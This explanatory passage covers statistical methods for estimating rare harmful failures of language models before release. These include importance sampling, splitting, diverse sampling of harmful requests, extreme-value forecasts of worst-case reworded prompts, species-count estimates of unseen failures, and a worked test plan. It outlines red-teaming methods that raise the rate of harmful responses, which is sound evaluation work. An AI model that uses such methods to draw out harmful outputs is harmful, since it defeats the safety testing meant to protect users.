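Most methods for estimating rare responses build some kind of proposal distribution, according to the overview in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Testers usually can't check whether the proposal covers all the failures, because they would need a large collection of real ones. Xun, Johnson and colleagues built such a collection for *PosteriorBench* (2026) by drawing 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelling all one billion with simple text rules. The resulting 21 tasks cover behaviours such as swearing and unexpected Chinese characters, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

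A sampler passes the first test on a task if at least 10% of its responses show the behaviour. Xun and colleagues then score those responses for coverage and realism by comparing them with real examples from the original model. Coverage is poor if the sampler gives too little probability to real examples, and realism is poor if it often produces examples that the original model would almost never give. Both scores are KL divergences (average logarithms of probability ratios), and a perfect sampler would score zero on each.

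No method was both cheap and faithful. The cheap ones stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour eventually did better, but it needed about a million runs to catch up, and the more elaborate training methods from earlier research were no more efficient. These are the scores for one swearing task, with coverage capped at 50:

| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Coverage score | Realism score |
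|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real examples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of several written instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Adapted from Angell and colleagues | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

A coverage score of 25 means that real examples are, on a geometric average, about 70 billion times less likely from the sampler than they should be. Importance sampling with such a sampler would almost certainly give an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Xun and colleagues also found that samplers with better scores gave more accurate estimates of the behaviour's probability. Blending a sampler with the original model improved both scores for every method they tried it on.

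The faithful sampler would be a poor choice for anyone who only wants the rate. In this task the model swears in about 5.6 of every 100,000 responses, so 3.7 million plain responses would contain about 200 examples. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%, without a proposal or any weights.

Xun and colleagues limited responses to 50 tokens, and the rules for recognising behaviours were much simpler than a judgement about medical advice. The difficulty doesn't seem to come from the model's small size, since the methods that use little compute were also unfaithful on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On two behaviours that needed a language model as judge, every method did worse than on the main tasks.

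### Estimates without weights

Testers can also break a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose 1 response in 10 is slightly careless, 1 in 10 of those is seriously careless, and two more steps of the same size lead to dangerous advice. The probability of dangerous advice is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Testers can estimate each factor from a few hundred responses at that step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard version, adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets each threshold from the scores seen so far, discards the samples below it and replaces them with variations on the remaining samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses similar steps without access to a model's internals.

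Splitting needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviours have no such score, because a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't. In the company's case, an answer that recommends two incompatible medicines may look careful until it names the second one.

Pernice and Aranguri instead extrapolate from a less safe variant of the model. They blend the two models in varying proportions, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, another small model, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose. They tried to identify which prompts with no failures in 100 responses would fail at least once in 100,000. Their method matched the accuracy of plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer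 responses, and it beat importance sampling. The test shows that the method ranks prompts well, which is easier than estimating their failure rates accurately. The straight line is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

### Varied responses

A tester who only wants to find a failure doesn't need weights. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a method that starts 1,024 short partial responses to a prompt, repeatedly keeps a fluent and varied subset, and completes only the last few. Like adaptive random testing, it avoids testing near-copies, which here are mostly refusals. The researchers tried it on four models with 100 harmful requests from each of four test suites. The table gives the average share of requests that produced at least one failed response.

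| Full responses per request | Independent sampling | Diverse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 97% | – |

The rows use different amounts of computing because the diverse sampler also generates fragments that it throws away. Generating its 16 responses takes about as many tokens as generating 184 full-length independent ones, and generating its 64 takes about as many as 208. Independent sampling at those budgets would succeed between 70% and 97% of the time. The 64 diverse responses therefore probably save computing, but the figures don't show that the 16 do. Human judges benefit more clearly, since they read 16 responses instead of 184.

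The share of failures among the chosen responses is a poor estimate of the failure rate. The selection favours unusual responses by an unknown amount, so weighting cannot correct the estimate.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

These methods all estimate failure probabilities for particular prompts, but a deployed model will receive many others, and even small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated failure probability rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording.

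Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger sample from the same distribution. Their method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample:

1. Measure the failure probability x of every prompt in a small sample.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln x), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
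4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 90,000.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

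The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A forecast fitted to only ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all harmful responses. Angell and colleagues avoided this shortcut by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict, fairly accurately, how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given failure probability. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both groups. Failures on new kinds of request would be harder to predict.

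Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide which of two language models should write attack prompts, when one was 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the failure probabilities the two options reached differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

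## Cost, order and stopping: combining the two methods

Most of the comparisons so far have used equal numbers of random and stratified tests, which is fair only if both kinds cost the same. Stratified tests usually cost more, because somebody has to define the strata and sort existing prompts into them or write new prompts for each. A tester who samples at random can spend that money on more tests.

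### How much more a stratified test may cost

In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul asked how much extra time per test would cancel the advantage of an ideal stratified method. Their model divides the input space into k strata, and in each stratum either every input reveals an error or none does. A random test takes one unit of time. A systematic tester, who is assumed to know the strata, tests each one once in random order and takes c units per test.

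Both testers want to reach a "degree of confidence" x, which here means that the strata they have tested contain a share x of all inputs. The systematic tester progresses steadily. The random tester starts faster but slows down as more tests land in strata already tested. With 100 equal strata and c = 2, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs by time 80 and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach about 80% at time 160, and after that the systematic tester is ahead.

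Böhme and Paul proved that random testing is faster on average if c is above

1 / (ex − ex²)

where e is about 2.718. For x = 0.9 this comes to 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing will cover 90% of the inputs sooner.

The bound follows from the expected share of inputs left untested. After n random tests, a stratum with a share p of the inputs is still untested with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). It therefore adds at most p·e^(−np) to the expected untested share, which is at most 1/(en) for any p. With k strata, the expected untested share is at most k/(en), so it falls to 1 − x by time k/(e(1 − x)) at the latest. The systematic tester needs xkc units of time to cover the same share. That is longer whenever c is above 1/(ex(1 − x)), which is the bound.

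For most programs, the true limit is lower than the bound, which applies to the worst case for random testing, in which one stratum is huge and the others are equally small. With equal strata, the limit at 90% is 2.6. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, also ran simulations with 1,000 strata, 20 of which contained errors, using four distributions of stratum sizes. At x = 0.99, the break-even point never exceeded 7, compared with a bound of 37.

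The result changes when the goal is to find as many errors as possible and the errors lie in tiny strata. In the most uneven distribution, most strata held less than a millionth of the inputs each, and small strata were more likely to contain errors. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing would still find as many errors as random testing if each systematic test took up to 100 times as much effort as a random one.

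### Starting at random and switching

Random testing makes its fastest progress at the start, so Böhme and Paul also proposed a hybrid that tests at random until the next new stratum is likely to take more than c units, then switches to systematic testing. With 1,000 equal strata and c = 5, it switches after reaching 800 strata, because finding another at random then takes five tests on average. In this example, the hybrid reaches every stratum in about 2,600 units, compared with 5,000 for systematic testing and 7,500 for random testing.

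A real tester doesn't know how many strata remain, so the hybrid fits a curve to the times of earlier discoveries to predict when the next will come. In the simulations it did at least as well as the better of the two methods, except for a period in the most uneven case, when it did slightly worse.

Two of the model's assumptions do not hold for language models. It assumes that errors are deterministic, so an input that fails once always fails, and that the strata are perfect, so one test is enough to judge a whole stratum. In the company's medicines stratum, 1 prompt in 100 fails, so one passing test gives almost no information about the stratum.

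Böhme and Paul point out that imperfect strata make systematic testing less efficient, so the real limit on time per test is probably even lower than their bound. But their model also assumes that the tester has no idea which strata contain errors, and it leaves out methods that look for a single failure. A red-teamer who correctly suspects the medicines stratum finds failures 100 times as often as a random tester, so they can take far more than four times as long per test and still be more efficient. The 41-millisecond figure is therefore not a time limit for red-teaming. Red-teamers can still usefully compare methods by results per unit of time, and start with the method that takes less time per test.

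### What red-teaming costs

In published figures, the most expensive step depends on what is being tested. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, cost $1,224 to build. Running the agents accounted for 70% of this, writing the tasks with language models for 26%, and automatic judging for 4%. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated search for jailbreaks, two runs cost $116. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the cost because three model judges scored every response, while generating the prompts cost almost nothing.

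Human work costs more than work by language models. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates what people would charge to produce conversation data for training and compares it with data from language models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses hate speech labels for TikTok comments from paid people and a larger set of labels from GPT-5.2.

| Work | Approximate cost per item |
|---|---|
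| People produce one sample of conversation data | $1.30 to $1.55 |
| Language models produce one sample | 1 to 2 cents |
| A coding agent carries out one task | 82 cents |
| A language model writes that task | 31 cents |
| A language model judges the agent's work | 5 cents |
| A person labels a short comment | 8 cents |
| A language model labels a short comment | 0.1 cents |

These figures exclude the work of developing a taxonomy. A team does that work once and can reuse the taxonomy for every model it tests later, so the extra work matters most when the team runs only one small evaluation.

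Suppose the company has $1,000 to look for dangerous advice about medicines. Prompts from its log are free, and new ones written by people cost $1.40 each. A language model can sort the log for 0.1 cents per prompt. One prompt in 100 is about medicines, so finding each medicine prompt in the log costs 10 cents. Running and judging a test costs 0.2 cents with an automatic judge, or $2 if a pharmacist reads every answer.

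| Source of prompts | Tests, automatic judge | Expected failures | Tests, pharmacist | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the log | 500,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Medicines prompts that people write | 713 | 7 | 294 | 2.9 |
| Medicines prompts that a model finds in the log | 9,800 | 98 | 476 | 4.8 |

When judging is cheap, random testing finds seven times as many failures as hand-written prompts, even though each hand-written prompt is 100 times as likely to fail. When a pharmacist reads every answer, hand-written prompts find about 60 times as many failures as random testing, because most of the money goes on judging and most judgements of random answers find no failure. Sorting the log automatically does best in both cases, finding twice as many failures as random testing when judging is cheap and about 95 times as many when a pharmacist does it.

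These figures assume that the company suspects the right stratum. If it is wrong, the tests in the last two rows find nothing. A twofold gain is hardly worth that risk, but a 95-fold gain may be. Long agent tasks resemble the pharmacist's case, because each run is expensive however the tester chooses it.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

To know when random testing has stopped paying, a tester needs to estimate how likely the next test is to show something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a rainforest from a limited sample. He treated each test as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The standard estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking wartime codes, is

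chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 random tests and 40 fail. Staff sort the failures by kind and find that one kind occurred 20 times, three others nine, four and two times, and five once each. The chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is then about 5 in 10,000. At a million prompts a day, users would meet about 500 failures a day of kinds the tests had not found. Finding the next new kind at random would take about 2,000 tests, so the company can compare the cost of those tests with the cost of a targeted search, as the hybrid requires.

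The formula works because every test in a random sample is equally likely to be the one that shows a kind no other test shows. If a kind occurs with probability p, the chance that the last test shows it and the other n − 1 tests do not is p(1 − p)^(n − 1). Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the last test shows a new kind. This sum is also the expected value of f₁ / n, since any of the n tests could equally have come last.

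A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as roughly f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The company has f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 1, which suggests about 12 unseen kinds besides the nine it knows, though counts this small make the estimate very unreliable.

Böhme tried the estimates on a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on many altered inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 execution paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later it was below one in a million. Chao1's estimate of the total number of paths was less steady, falling from about 6,370 at 12 hours to 5,408 after a week, by which time the fuzzer had found 5,392.

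For rare harms, the estimate has several weaknesses:

- It depends on how finely staff divide the failures. If they treat all 40 as different, the estimate rises to 40 in 10,000. If they treat them all as one kind, it falls to zero.
- It is imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the formula to study facts that appear only once in training data, quotes a general guarantee. For 10,000 tests at 95% confidence, the margin of error is five percentage points, about 100 times the company's estimate.
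- It covers only what the sampling method can reach, and ignores how much damage a failure does.

Targeted sampling invalidates the estimate. Suppose a red-teamer adds 10,000 variations of a jailbreak that already works, and they reveal no new kinds of failure. The formula then halves the estimate to 2.5 in 10,000, although users are as likely as before to meet a new kind of failure. Extra tests in a stratum full of unusual failures could instead raise the estimate.

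Böhme assumes that the chance of each kind stays the same throughout testing. His fuzzer broke this assumption by building on inputs that had found something new. In trials on six programs the resulting bias shrank over time, but it could still cause large errors. Ten minutes into one run, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark, but it had covered 83.3% by then.

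He also requires that the same input always produce the same kind of behaviour, but allows random choices to count as part of the input. For a language model, this works if each test samples one response to a fresh prompt.

### Checking the results as they come in

Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, calculate in advance how many random tests are enough, instead of estimating this during testing. Their calculation applies to a list of targets in a program's source code, such as statements to execute. A language model has no comparable list, so testers usually have to judge progress from the results.

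Testers who keep checking their estimate and stop as soon as it looks low can be misled, because some low estimates are luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester looks. The derivation uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. The gambler gains money when a test shows nothing new and loses money when it shows a new kind of failure. As long as the true chance is at least u, the odds don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the gambler's money does reach 20 times the stake, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance is below u.

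Early tests reveal many new kinds of failure, which could ruin the gambler, so the method averages over gamblers who start at different times. Li and colleagues tested it on real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The limit held throughout the first 3,000 tests in 97.3% of runs, and it was tighter than limits based on the Good-Turing formula. Showing that the chance of a new kind was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A tolerance of 10% is far too high for rare harms, but the method works for any tolerance.

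The method also allows targeted sampling if the tester weights the results, knows how much more often each input appears in the tests than in real use, and keeps part of the sample random.

In another version, an automatic judge labels most sessions and people check a random selection. This cut human labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. At the 82 cents per agent run that *VeriHarm-Bench* paid, the extra sessions would cost about $4,800, so this version saves money only if a human label costs more than about $2.25.

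Other recent work uses the same statistics for different purposes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates how much new material further sampling from language models would produce, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how many of the conditions a sensor system encounters in use were too rare in its data.

### A plan for 20,000 tests

Suppose the company can run 20,000 tests before it releases its next model. The model has three faults that the company doesn't know about. It gives wrong doses for children in 1 of every 100 everyday health prompts, or 900 times a day. It recommends dangerous combinations in 1 of every 100 medicines prompts, or 100 times a day. It drops warnings from medication notes in 1 of every 4,000 writing and editing prompts, or 100 times a day.

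The company starts with a pilot of 5,000 prompts drawn at random from recent traffic. It replays them before release, as Williams and colleagues did, and collects one response to each. The pilot has a 0.99 probability of finding the wrong doses, but only a 0.39 probability of finding each of the other faults. It also measures how often the judge raises false alarms and roughly how large the strata are.

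Suppose the pilot produces five failures, all wrong doses for children. No kind of failure has occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. The true chance is 2 in 10,000, so stopping here would be a mistake. Even a pilot with no failures would rule out only overall failure rates above 6 in 10,000.

Half of the next 5,000 tests are allocated proportionally across the strata. The pilot's failures were all in everyday health, so that stratum gets 1,000 of the remaining tests, and so does the closely related medicines stratum. Programming gets the other 500 because a failure there, such as working malware, could do serious damage.

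| Stratum | Pilot (average) | Proportional half | Extra tests | Total before fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Programming | 1,500 | 750 | 500 | 2,750 |
| General knowledge | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Everyday health | 450 | 225 | 1,000 | 1,675 |
| Combining medicines | 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,075 |

This stage is almost certain to find the dangerous combinations, and it should give the engineers about ten examples to work from. It has only a 0.22 chance of finding the missing warnings, which brings the chance of having found them by now to 0.53. Weighting the 10,000 results by stratum size also gives an estimate of the model's failures per day. The true figure is 1,100, and the estimate's standard error is about 250.

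The engineers then fix every fault the tests found. The old results are weak evidence about the repaired model, so the company uses its last 10,000 tests on fresh random prompts. If all of them pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day, with 95% confidence. This limit includes kinds of failure that the earlier tests missed. If the missing warnings are still a problem, the sample has a 63% chance of revealing it.

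The table shows the chance that each of the two rarer faults escapes all 20,000 tests, and what would happen if the company replaced the mixed allocation with 5,000 more random tests:

| Fault | This plan | Random tests throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combinations | Almost 0 | 0.14 |
| Missing warnings | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The mixed allocation nearly eliminates one risk but slightly increases the other. Extremely rare failures and new jailbreaks still need targeted tests with a separate budget.

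The company should write down its stopping rule before the first test. If it can tolerate up to 300 failures a day, it releases the model only when all 10,000 fresh tests pass. A model that fails 300 times a day would pass with probability 0.05, one that fails 100 times a day with probability 0.37, and one that fails ten times a day with probability 0.90, so the company will sometimes hold back a model that is good enough.

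If one test fails, the company can leave the fault in place and accept a weaker limit of 4.7 in 10,000, provided it can tolerate 470 such failures a day. Or it can fix the fault and pay for another fresh sample. Every new attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck, so a company that allows itself two attempts needs about 12,300 tests without a failure in each, instead of 10,000, to keep the total risk at 5%.

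A company can use the limit from Li and colleagues if it wants to check the results after every test and release the model as soon as the evidence allows. For a tolerance of 3 in 10,000, their formula requires about 15,000 tests in a row with no new kind of failure, 50% more than if the company had fixed the sample size in advance.
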